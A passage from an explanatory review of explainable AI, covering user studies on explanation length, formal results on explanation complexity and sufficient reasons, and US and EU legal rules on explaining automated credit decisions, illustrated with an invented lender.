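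Participants were mostly more satisfied when they could answer faster, and they found short rule sets with few concepts easier to use. This is only weak evidence that people prefer short explanations in general. The participants were online workers, who earn more per hour when they finish sooner, as Lage and colleagues acknowledge, and they had no reason to care about an alien's diet beyond answering the question.

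### Visible weights and overlooked mistakes

A careful reader could work out the right answer from the alien rules. A real model can be wrong, and we might expect people who understand its reasoning to notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, after publicly registering their hypotheses.

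Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. Only the description of the model differed. The model used either two of the facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. In the two-feature model, each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot added $1,000.

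In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth of them worked without a model. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 750 people and prices closer to the national average. The researchers measured three things:

- **Understanding.** People who saw the two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions. People who saw all eight were the worst, behind those who saw no weights at all.
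- **Following good advice.** On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people who had an eight-feature model with hidden weights. In both cases, they would have been more accurate if they had simply copied the model.
- **Correcting bad advice.** The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overvalued it. People who could see the weights corrected this less than people who couldn't.

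One possible reason, suggested by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, is that the numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. People may also have raised their own estimates because they had just worked out the model's high price for themselves. It seems less likely that they deferred to the model because a visible calculation looks like a justification, since people who saw the weights did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments.

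The third experiment asked 1,000 people to estimate all the prices before they heard anything about a model. It measured how far they then moved towards the model's prediction, using a ratio called the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the two-feature model with visible weights had no more influence than the eight-feature model with hidden ones. But seeing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting the mistake, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment carefully.

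In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model without first guessing its predictions. Again, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes less than those who didn't. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, both groups corrected the model more, and the weights no longer made a significant difference. This fits the explanation that even two weights drew attention away from the apartment, although showing two weights also made the model easiest to predict.

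Kulesza's fullest explanations worked best, which seems to conflict with the eight-weight result, but the tasks were quite different. Kulesza's participants had plenty of time and only had to describe the recommender, and an overview of the process helps with that. People using the eight weights had to do a long calculation for every apartment. They could also fully understand the two-feature model, while Kulesza's partial explanations left out steps that people needed in order to describe the process.

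### Detail on request

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. Designers call this progressive disclosure. MYCIN's WHY command was an early form of it. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, recommended it for explanations of AI systems after two studies of the "E-meter", a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is.

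Springer and Whittaker analysed the answers of 74 people who wrote about recent emotional experiences using two versions of a program. The program was a linear model that added up the weights of individual words. One version showed only a meter for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word to show its effect. Before trying them, people expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards, half the people (37) preferred each version, and they trusted both about equally.

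Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although scores on a standard questionnaire showed no difference in mental workload. Others disliked the colours because they revealed mistakes. One person's most negative thought centred on the word "isolated", which the program had marked as unimportant. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain meter believed it took the whole context into account, but it did not, because both versions used the same model.

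Detail helped people notice errors here, but made them harder to notice in the apartment experiments. The difference is probably due to where the errors were. The E-meter coloured the words it had misjudged, and the writers knew what they had meant. The apartment model's weights were the same for every apartment, so they didn't draw attention to an odd layout.

For the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students. Six saw the colours while writing, and the other six only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students objected that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, although people use the word more when they are unhappy. Four thought the colours contradicted the meter. The colours showed how the model treated each word but did not make clear how it combined the words into a rating. These students had assumed that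 the rating depended on the number of positive and negative words, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

The researchers concluded that users may benefit from simple feedback at first, which hides possible errors and lets them form a rough idea of how the program works, with more detail available later. Only six people tried detail on request, and the study didn't measure whether it improved their understanding. Another drawback of the recommendation is that hiding errors was part of what led people to overrate the plain meter.

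In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) studied a program that recommended tweets to researchers and explained its recommendations at three levels of detail. The basic level highlighted the user's interests in the tweet and gave a similarity score. One click opened a chart comparing each interest with each keyword, and another showed the steps of the calculation. The 31 participants' opinions of each level depended on their personal characteristics and on the purpose of the explanation, such as building trust or saving time. Chatti and colleagues took this as a reason to let users choose the level of detail, though the study didn't test understanding.

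Anik and Bunt (2026) tested this more directly in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, using explanations of the data used to train an AI system, including how it was collected and its intended use. Thirty-two people assessed AI systems using short or detailed explanations, with and without progressive disclosure, which reveals details on request. Detailed explanations increased mental effort, and progressive disclosure didn't reliably reduce it, perhaps because people needed the details for their task and opened most of them. Progressive disclosure did make people feel they had learned more.

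### The illusion of understanding

Participants in Anik and Bunt's study preferred the detailed explanations despite the effort. They gave the systems higher ratings for trust and fairness, and felt they understood them better. The researchers concluded that designers should embrace detail instead of minimising it. In a workshop paper on the same study, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), they were more cautious and warned that detail might give people an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding something more deeply than they do.

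Researchers can tell whether a feeling of understanding is an illusion only by comparing it with a test of what people know. Anik and Bunt asked participants to list each system's advantages and disadvantages, then judged how accurate the lists were. They found this a poor test, because people could draw different but defensible conclusions from the same information, and a plausible list doesn't require deep understanding. The higher ratings may therefore reflect real understanding, an illusion or both. Anik and Bunt also noticed that participants skipped parts of the detailed explanations, which could leave them confident but only partly informed.

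Short explanations can create an illusion too. Some people filled a gap in the explanation of the plain E-meter by guessing, too generously, that it considered the context of their writing. In Anik and Bunt's study, however, short explanations sometimes made people doubtful, and readers who notice that something is missing may be better off than those who don't.

People's stated confidence in a model doesn't always match how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two weights rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights. But they followed the predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence didn't reappear in the second experiment. In medicine, over-reliance may be the bigger worry. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study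 by Bussone and colleagues in which very detailed explanations from a clinical support system increased trust but also led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but lowered trust.

### Choosing causes and matching the reader

Length and detail are crude measures, because an extra sentence can contain a fact the reader needs or something they already know. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied this with a logic-based program that detects events such as illegal fishing. A full record of its reasoning includes steps that people take for granted, for example that someone on a yacht is wherever the yacht is.

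The researchers wrote three rules for simplifying these records, each of which removed one type of information. Applying the rules one after another produced explanations with fewer and fewer causes. Then 123 online participants and five industry experts rated explanations about maritime patrols and weather forecasts.

People generally preferred the more complex explanations, but only after the program had removed the low-level logic. Their ratings depended on whether the causes fitted together. They marked explanations down for including common sense or background knowledge they considered unnecessary, and the experts needed less background than the others. Blom and colleagues concluded that the types of cause an explanation includes matter more than its complexity. They couldn't determine exactly when to leave out background knowledge, because this varied with the scenario and the person.

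Psychologists had already found preferences for both simpler and more complex explanations, as Blom and colleagues describe in their review. In Lombrozo's experiments on invented alien diseases, people tended to favour explanations with fewer causes but switched to more complex ones when they learned those were more probable. Zemla and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to everyday explanations with more causal mechanisms. Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people liked details even when they considered them irrelevant to the event.

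That last result is a reason not to judge explanations by satisfaction alone. It also differs from Blom's finding that people disliked unnecessary information. Irrelevant details can make a story more vivid, but they probably don't do the same for a rule about yachts. Blom's participants only rated their satisfaction, so it is unclear whether the explanations they preferred would have helped them decide which boats to investigate.

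A language model can now rewrite an explanation for any reader on request, without the ratings that the builders of Wallis and Shortliffe's system had to enter by hand. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with questions about the world, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer 400 questions for adults with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. Three people then judged which level each answer suited, without knowing which level was intended.

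The majority verdict matched the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Most answers seemed written for high school readers. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also collected answers from websites aimed at each level, and these matched 79% of the time. That comparison is demanding because the researchers had chosen the web answers to fit the levels.

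GPT-4 did write longer answers for higher levels, averaging 4.6 sentences for the lowest, 7.1 for the middle and 8.5 for the highest across all 13,392 questions. But answers for different levels overlapped heavily in their scores on standard readability formulas, so graduates often got a longer answer that was no more advanced. Three smaller models from other developers showed a similar overlap.

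In a second study, people at each level of education rated how well answers suited their own needs, considering whether they learned anything new and whether the answer connected with what they already knew. They rated GPT-4's answers about 20% less suitable than the web answers, and the gap was widest for people with a high school or graduate education.

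## What theory says about the cost of simplifying

A mathematical proof can cover every possible explanation of a given length, while experiments can compare only explanations already written. Other proofs concern how much computation it takes to find a good explanation. None of these proofs account for the reader, so any conclusion about people needs separate evidence.

### The least error at each length

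Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model. Rao measures its length by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes the function. The least error achievable at length k is then

ε(k) = the lowest error of any explanation g with K(g) ≤ k,

where K(g) is the Kolmogorov complexity of g. A second function, κ(δ), turns the question round and gives the shortest length at which some explanation has an error of at most δ.

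The lowest possible error never rises as k grows, because every explanation that fits into k bits also fits into k + 1. This applies only to the best explanation at each length. A badly chosen long explanation can still be worse than a short one. The two-feature rule for the lender, for example, did no better than "always approve".

If length means the number of features used, the error ε in the lender example is 37.5% with no features, 12.5% with one or two, and zero with three.

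Rao also proves that beyond some length the steps stop getting bigger, and takes this as support for diminishing returns from extra length. But once an explanation is as long as the model's own shortest description, the error is zero and no steps remain. The theorem would be true even if the steps stopped getting bigger only at that length, so it doesn't rule out a large late step, like the one at the lender's third feature.

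Rao's main result, the complexity gap theorem, is that any explanation significantly shorter than the model's shortest description must differ from the model on at least one input. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its program would be a description of the model shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

The theorem guarantees one mistake but not a second. How much one mistake matters depends on how error is measured. The guarantor rule has a much lower average error than "always approve", but the two have the same worst-case error, which is the largest error on any input, because each gets at least one yes/no decision completely wrong.

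Some models can't be simplified much without becoming inaccurate. If a model's yes/no outputs were random, a short explanation could predict them little better than guessing. Rao overstates this by arguing that even explanations almost as long as the full table of outputs would be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. A program that listed the correct outputs for the first nine-tenths of the inputs and answered "no" to the rest would be about a tenth shorter than the table and wrong at most a tenth of the time. The counting argument in Rao's proof supports the one-quarter figure only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

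### Why more inputs need longer explanations

For models with numerical outputs, Rao's bounds depend on the model being L-Lipschitz, a smoothness condition under which the output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Each of the model's d input features is a number from 0 to 1, and the explanation's output must be within δ of the model's for every input.

One explanation that always works divides the space of possible inputs into a grid and gives the model's output at the centre of each cell. The cells must be small enough that the output can't change by more than δ between the centre and a corner. This takes about L√d / 2δ cells along each side of the grid. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the numbers are:

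| Input features | Cells along each side | Cells in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 9 | 15 | 38 billion |

The total grows exponentially with the number of features and more slowly with accuracy. Halving δ multiplies the total by 2ᵈ, which is 16 for four features and 512 for nine.

The grid shows that a certain length is enough, but not that it is necessary. A model that always returns 0.5 is smooth, and one short sentence explains it no matter how many features it has. Rao also gives a lower bound on length for every smooth model, but this constant model is a counterexample. The bound is also weak, because the length it requires grows only in proportion to d.

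A different counting argument does show that explanations of the hardest smooth models grow exponentially longer with the number of features. The argument uses a flat surface divided into a grid, where each cell may or may not have a small bump. If the bumps are taller than 2δ, no explanation can be within δ of two different surfaces, so every surface needs its own explanation. N cells allow 2ᴺ surfaces, so some surfaces need explanations of about N bits. If δ is small enough for several bumps to fit along each side of the grid, N grows exponentially with the number of features.

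Real data may require far fewer cells, because features often vary together. Rao's example is a model with 1,000 features whose data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. The exponent is then 10 instead of 1,000, but with L = 1 and δ = 0.1 the number of cells is still in the billions.

Local explanations can avoid this growth by covering very little. Within a distance of δ/L from a chosen case, the output can't change by more than δ, so "the output here is about 0.7" is accurate enough. The length of that statement depends on the number of decimal places, not the number of features. With nine features and the same L and δ, the statement covers at most about three billionths of the space. It also mentions no features, so few readers would accept it as an explanation.

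Rao claims that the length grows only logarithmically for larger neighbourhoods too, but the proof has a gap. It divides the neighbourhood into small regions and describes a program that returns the right value for each one, without counting the bits needed to store those values. Those bits can make the growth exponential again. A weaker result holds for neighbourhoods of any size. At a given length, the best local explanation has a worst-case error no higher than that of the best global one, because the global explanation can also be used locally.

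### Short programs and human readers

Rao equates the length of the shortest program with the least mental effort needed to understand a function, but offers no evidence for this. The two can differ widely. Suppose a lender approves applicant number n whenever the nth digit of π is even. A short program can make these decisions, but hardly anyone could predict them. A price list with 10,000 unrelated entries, by contrast, needs a long program, yet anyone can look up a price.

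Lage and colleagues' experiments with alien recipes and medicines provide more direct evidence. A standard way to shorten a program is to define a repeated combination of conditions once and then use its name, but this slowed readers down.

Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be calculated in general. Changing the programming language can change every length by up to a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a large network but could easily exceed the length of the lender's whole rule. Rao leaves measures that better match human thinking to future work.

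This missing link weakens Rao's conclusion that no set of regulations can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. Rao argues that models can become arbitrarily complex, so for any limit on what people can handle, there will be a model whose shortest description exceeds it. Every explanation of that model within the limit must then contain an error.

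But an unavoidable error may still be negligible. A lender with billions of possible applicants might follow the three-feature rule except for one applicant in a million, chosen at random. A program that listed the exceptions would be enormous, yet the three-feature rule alone would be right 99.9999% of the time. Rao's conclusion follows only if a single wrong output counts as a serious error. It also concerns explanations of the whole model, while a person refused a loan may need only the reason for that refusal.

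A regulator who sets both a maximum length and a maximum error for explanations may be asking for one that doesn't exist, such as a two-feature explanation of the lender with at most one mistake. Rao suggests either limiting the complexity of models, accepting some error, or giving up on explanations that people can understand. Rao also recommends setting separate requirements for each purpose, which can reduce the number of inputs an explanation has to cover.

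### Reasons for one case and for every case

An explanation can also list the features that determine an output instead of imitating the model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares such lists for single cases and for whole models. Like Darwiche and Hirth's, its local sufficient reasons guarantee one output, but these can include unnecessary features. A reason without unnecessary features is called minimal.

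A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the model's output for every input. For the lender, the set is income, default record and guarantor, because the postcode never matters once the other three are known. This set is less informative than the lender's rule because it doesn't show how the three features combine.

The proofs also use contrastive reasons. A local contrastive reason is a set of features that, if changed, can change the output for a particular case while all other features stay the same. For the applicant with a high income, no past default and a guarantor, changing the income alone has no effect, but changing the income and removing the guarantor leads to a refusal. Income and guarantor together are therefore a contrastive reason.

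A global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. Otherwise, someone could change an output without altering any feature in the sufficient reason. A set that overlaps with every set in a collection is called a hitting set. The smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest hitting set for the contrastive reasons of all possible inputs.

Bassan and colleagues give an example with three contrastive reasons, {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}. The set {2,4} contains at least one feature from each, because feature 2 is in the first two and feature 4 is in the last two. No smaller set does, because no single feature is in all three.

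This illustrates hitting sets, but the three sets couldn't be the full list for a real model. The sets {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} also hit all three, whereas the paper proves that every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. If changing features 1 and 2 together changes an output, then making the two changes one at a time must change the output at one of the steps. One of the features can therefore change an output by itself, perhaps for a slightly different input, so the full list would also contain {1} or {2}.

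The same argument applies to larger contrastive reasons. The minimal global reason consists of exactly the features that can each change the output on their own for at least one input. In the lender example, it includes all three relevant features but not the postcode.

A single case can have many minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose another lender approves anyone who meets at least five of ten conditions. For an applicant who meets all ten, any five are enough, so there are 252 minimal sufficient reasons. If the lender instead requires ten of 20 conditions, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756. The global reason is unique in both cases, but it includes every condition.

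### Hard to compute or hard to read

Global reasons are easier to search for because they are unique. A program can start with all the features and go through them one by one, dropping each if the remaining features are still sufficient. For a global reason, every order leads to the same smallest set, but for a local reason the order can change the result. With the applicant who has all three advantages, dropping the guarantor first leads to "high income and no past default", while dropping income first leads to the shorter reason "has a guarantor".

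How hard the search is also depends on the type of model. The table shows the difficulty of deciding whether a sufficient reason exists with at most a given number of features:

| Model | Reason for one case | Reason for every case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

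An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve. NP contains problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time given the right evidence, and coNP contains those for which a "no" answer can be checked this way. Σ₂ᴾ contains both NP and coNP. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class.

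In a linear model, each feature adds a known amount to a score. To explain one case, a program can fix the features that contribute most until the others can no longer reverse the decision. A global reason, however, has to work for every combination of features. Suppose a lender approves scores of at least T points and one feature is worth a single point. That feature matters only if the others can add up to exactly T − 1, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for checking this when the numbers are very large.

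For a decision tree, a program can check a global reason by comparing pairs of the tree's endpoints, but finding the shortest local reason can mean searching through a vast number of candidate sets. The same is true for neural networks, where even checking one set is hard.

The hitting-set link and the uniqueness of the global reason are proven without further assumptions. But the differences in difficulty for linear models and decision trees depend on P differing from NP, which is still unproved. The difference for neural networks depends on the stronger assumption that NP differs from coNP. If P equalled NP, programs could solve all six problems in polynomial time.

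Bassan and colleagues follow earlier work in calling a model interpretable if a program can compute its explanations efficiently. This measures how much work the computer does, not how easily a person can read the explanation. A program might need a very long time to find that a linear model depends on only three of its features, but anyone could read the result. For a decision tree, it might quickly return a list of 200 features, which would be hard to read. The results also describe the models of each type that are hardest to explain, so a particular model may be much easier.

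In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) acknowledge that strict global reasons often include nearly every feature, which makes them less informative. They also study a relaxed version based on Koriche and Bounia's measure, the average agreement between inputs that share the chosen features. If 80% agreement is enough, the lender's global reason shrinks to just the guarantor.

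This average never falls when a feature is added, so dropping features one at a time still leads to a minimal set. Bassan and colleagues prove that a program can do this in polynomial time for any black box, provided it measures agreement on a fixed dataset. For a single case, adding a feature can lower the figure. The lender approves 62.5% of all applicants but only 25% of those without a guarantor, so for someone approved without a guarantor, adding that fact to the explanation makes the approval look less likely. Finding a minimal relaxed reason for one case is NP-hard, even for decision trees.

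### Explaining a coarser network first

Neural networks are among the hardest models to explain in this way, but researchers can reduce the work by shrinking the network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, do this for image classifiers. The standard method starts with every pixel in the explanation and tries to remove them one by one. Each time, software called a verifier checks whether small changes to the removed pixels could alter the classification. Their method, called abstraction and refinement, runs most of these checks on a coarser network:

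1. Merge neurons that behave similarly until about 10% of the neurons remain. The coarse network returns a range for each class, wide enough to contain the original network's output.
2. Try to remove a pixel. If the lowest possible value for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible value for every other class, the pixel can go.
3. If the ranges overlap, find an altered image that might change the classification and run it through the original network. If the classification does change, the pixel must stay.
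4. Otherwise, restore another 10% of the neurons and try the same pixel again, returning to the full network if necessary.

The paper gives the example of a toy network that has three input features and predicts class 2. If features 2 and 3 are fixed, the coarse network gives 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so the two features are sufficient. If only feature 3 is fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the coarse network can't show whether feature 3 is sufficient by itself. A slightly finer network narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which shows that it is.

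Simplifying the network makes its explanation longer, because a coarser network leaves more uncertainty about the output and only fixing more features can remove it. As the network becomes more detailed, the explanation shrinks until it is minimal for the original network.

Bassan and colleagues compared their method with the standard one on three sets of images. The table gives average times, and average explanation sizes when both methods had to stop after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively:

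| Images | Time, standard | Time, coarse first | Pixels, standard | Pixels, coarse first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (784 pixels) | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| Small photographs (1,024 pixels) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The new method took 36% to 56% less time. Without a time limit, both methods would reach the same explanation. Even the new method needed almost three hours for a traffic sign, and these networks are tiny by current standards. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 3% to 25% of its explanations were sufficient. Anchors doesn't aim for certainty, so it was bound to do worse on this test.

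The explanation is also guaranteed to be sufficient only when the value of each removed pixel changes by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for the photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a change is barely visible. In a separate test on handwritten digits, raising the limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219. A guarantee that covers larger changes needs a longer explanation, much as a wider neighbourhood did for Rao's smooth models.

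The order of removal also affects how many pixels remain, because one image can have many minimal explanations. Trying to remove the least influential pixels first left 153 on average, while trying them in their original order left 231. Either set can be minimal, meaning that no remaining pixel can be removed, even if a smaller set exists.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the process by removing many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately isn't enough, because two pixels that are unimportant individually can be decisive together. Likewise, the lender's applicant with all three advantages could still get the loan after losing either the high income or the guarantor, but not after losing both. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a group of pixels before removing them.

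On one traffic-sign network, FAME produced explanations averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VERIX+, the leading earlier method. Checking that FAME's explanations were minimal raised its time to 138 seconds, so most of the speedup came from not guaranteeing minimality. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. For the four smaller networks in their main comparison, the final explanations still averaged between 114 and 333 features.

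## How much explanation the law asks for

Even an explanation that a computer has proved minimal can list hundreds of features, too many for a letter refusing someone a loan. Lawmakers and courts have had to decide what such a letter must contain. Under US credit law, lenders have to give only the main reasons. In the EU, people must be able to understand a decision well enough to contest it.

### The principal reasons for a refusal

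The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B sets out what lenders must do to comply. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. Regulation B requires the "principal" reasons and doesn't accept two explanations that could apply to almost anyone a lender turns down: that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards, and that the applicant's credit score was too low.

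The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these duties, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It cites no evidence for that figure. Under a separate law on credit reports, lenders that rely on a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. They must still give the reasons for the refusal, because a low score and a refused loan can have different causes.

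Regulation B allows the reasons to be very coarse. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved in too recently, and it need not explain how or why a factor counted. But the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and they can't omit a principal one. The regulation puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, because these requirements apply even if the applicant can't see a factor's relevance, as might happen with "age of automobile".

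For lenders that use scoring systems, the commentary accepts two methods of choosing the reasons, or any other method with similar results. The two methods compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

The invented lender's rule can be written as a scoring system that gives two points for a guarantor, one for a high income and one for a clean record, and requires two points for approval. An applicant with a low income, a past default and no guarantor scores zero. Applicants with exactly two points have either a guarantor alone or both a high income and a clean record. If every combination is equally likely, these applicants average one point for the guarantor and half a point for each of the other two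 factors. The averages for all applicants are the same, so both methods put the missing guarantor first.

A notice could then list the missing guarantor, the income and the past default. All three reasons are true, but the applicant wouldn't learn how the lender's rule combines them. A guarantor alone would have been enough, while a higher income alone would have changed nothing.

The advice about four reasons has a bigger effect when a model uses more factors. Suppose a lender scores 40 factors and an applicant falls equally short on all of them. Any four reasons would be accurate, but together they would account for only a tenth of the shortfall, so the applicant could fix all four and still not get the loan.

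### Complex models and withdrawn guidance

The CFPB once took the position, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. In a second circular (2023), it told lenders not to choose reasons from its sample checklist if none accurately described the refusal.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal left Regulation B and its commentary in place, so lenders must still give accurate reasons whatever model they use. However, the agency's explicit statement that a model's complexity is no excuse is no longer in effect. The CFPB has since removed or narrowed three other protections in Regulation B. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over those changes on 29 October 2026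 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Colorado will require a different kind of explanation. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. If the AI refuses a loan, they must also show the customer all the data it used and provide a way to correct mistakes. A customer could then spot another person's default in their file, but a list of 200 correct entries wouldn't show which ones affected the decision.

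### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit-rating company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

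Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. This information suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted the company to provide scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

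The Vienna court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which decided it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges noted that the word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" or "relevant" in some language versions of the GDPR and to "significant" in others, and they treated these meanings as complementary. People have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data.

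The Court found that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The GDPR lets people give their views on an automated decision and contest it, and the Court reasoned that they can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The explanation must at least make clear which of their personal data the company used, however complex the calculation.

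The ruling does not prevent companies from offering a formula as an extra or require them to shorten an explanation that is already simple. The lender's one-sentence rule would probably satisfy the Court.

### What would have changed the result

The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and it is closely related to the contrastive reasons that Bassan and colleagues study.

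The applicant with a low income, a past default and no guarantor would be approved under 10 of the 15 other combinations of the four features. Only two of those 10 involve no unnecessary changes. The applicant could add a guarantor, or have both a high income and a clean record. Describing these two options reveals the lender's whole rule.

An applicant with a high income, a past default and no guarantor would learn less. They would learn that either a guarantor or a clean record would have been enough, but not that their high income mattered too. To find that out, they would have to ask about the effect of a lower income.

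Real models allow far more possible changes. With twenty yes/no features, any application has more than a million alternatives, and the Court gave no method for choosing among them. A company could truthfully tell someone that being ten years older would have changed the result, and leave out a change the person could make. The Court also presented counterfactuals as one kind of explanation a judge might accept, and did not require them in every case.

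In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet also has to explain any difference between the favourable result it gave her and the profile that led to the refusal. Otherwise she could receive a clear explanation of a score that did not lead to the refusal.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, contains another right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text. This right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of any high-risk system listed in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

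Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 can cover decisions by a loan officer who relies on software, whereas the GDPR provision in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. But Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. This may limit its practical impact, according to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

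It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the date for Article 86 unchanged but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk.

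An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. A transitional provision in the Omnibus makes the lender's argument look stronger. For high-risk systems already in use when the classification rules take effect, the Act generally applies only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this provision could keep an unchanged credit model outside Article 86 indefinitely, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

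### Three letters to the same applicant

The letters below show what the applicant with a low income, a past default and no guarantor might read under each standard. The third assumes that a loan officer made the final decision.

| Standard | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Regulation B | Principal reasons: guarantor, income, past default. |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | We used your income, your default record and whether you had a guarantor. We would have approved the loan if you had a guarantor, or if you had both a high income and no past default. |
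| Article 86 | Our software recommended a refusal, and a loan officer agreed. The main elements were your low income, your past default and the lack of a guarantor. |

The second letter is the most useful to someone deciding what to do next. It also shows that the lender did not use the postcode. The American list can't show this, because it might leave out a factor that was used but was less important. The third letter identifies who made the decision, which could help an applicant who wants a person to reconsider it. Article 86 doesn't explicitly require the lender to explain how the elements combine.

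All three explanations are local. None of the standards sets both a strict maximum length and a maximum error for the whole model, which Rao warned could be impossible to satisfy together.

### What short reasons can hide

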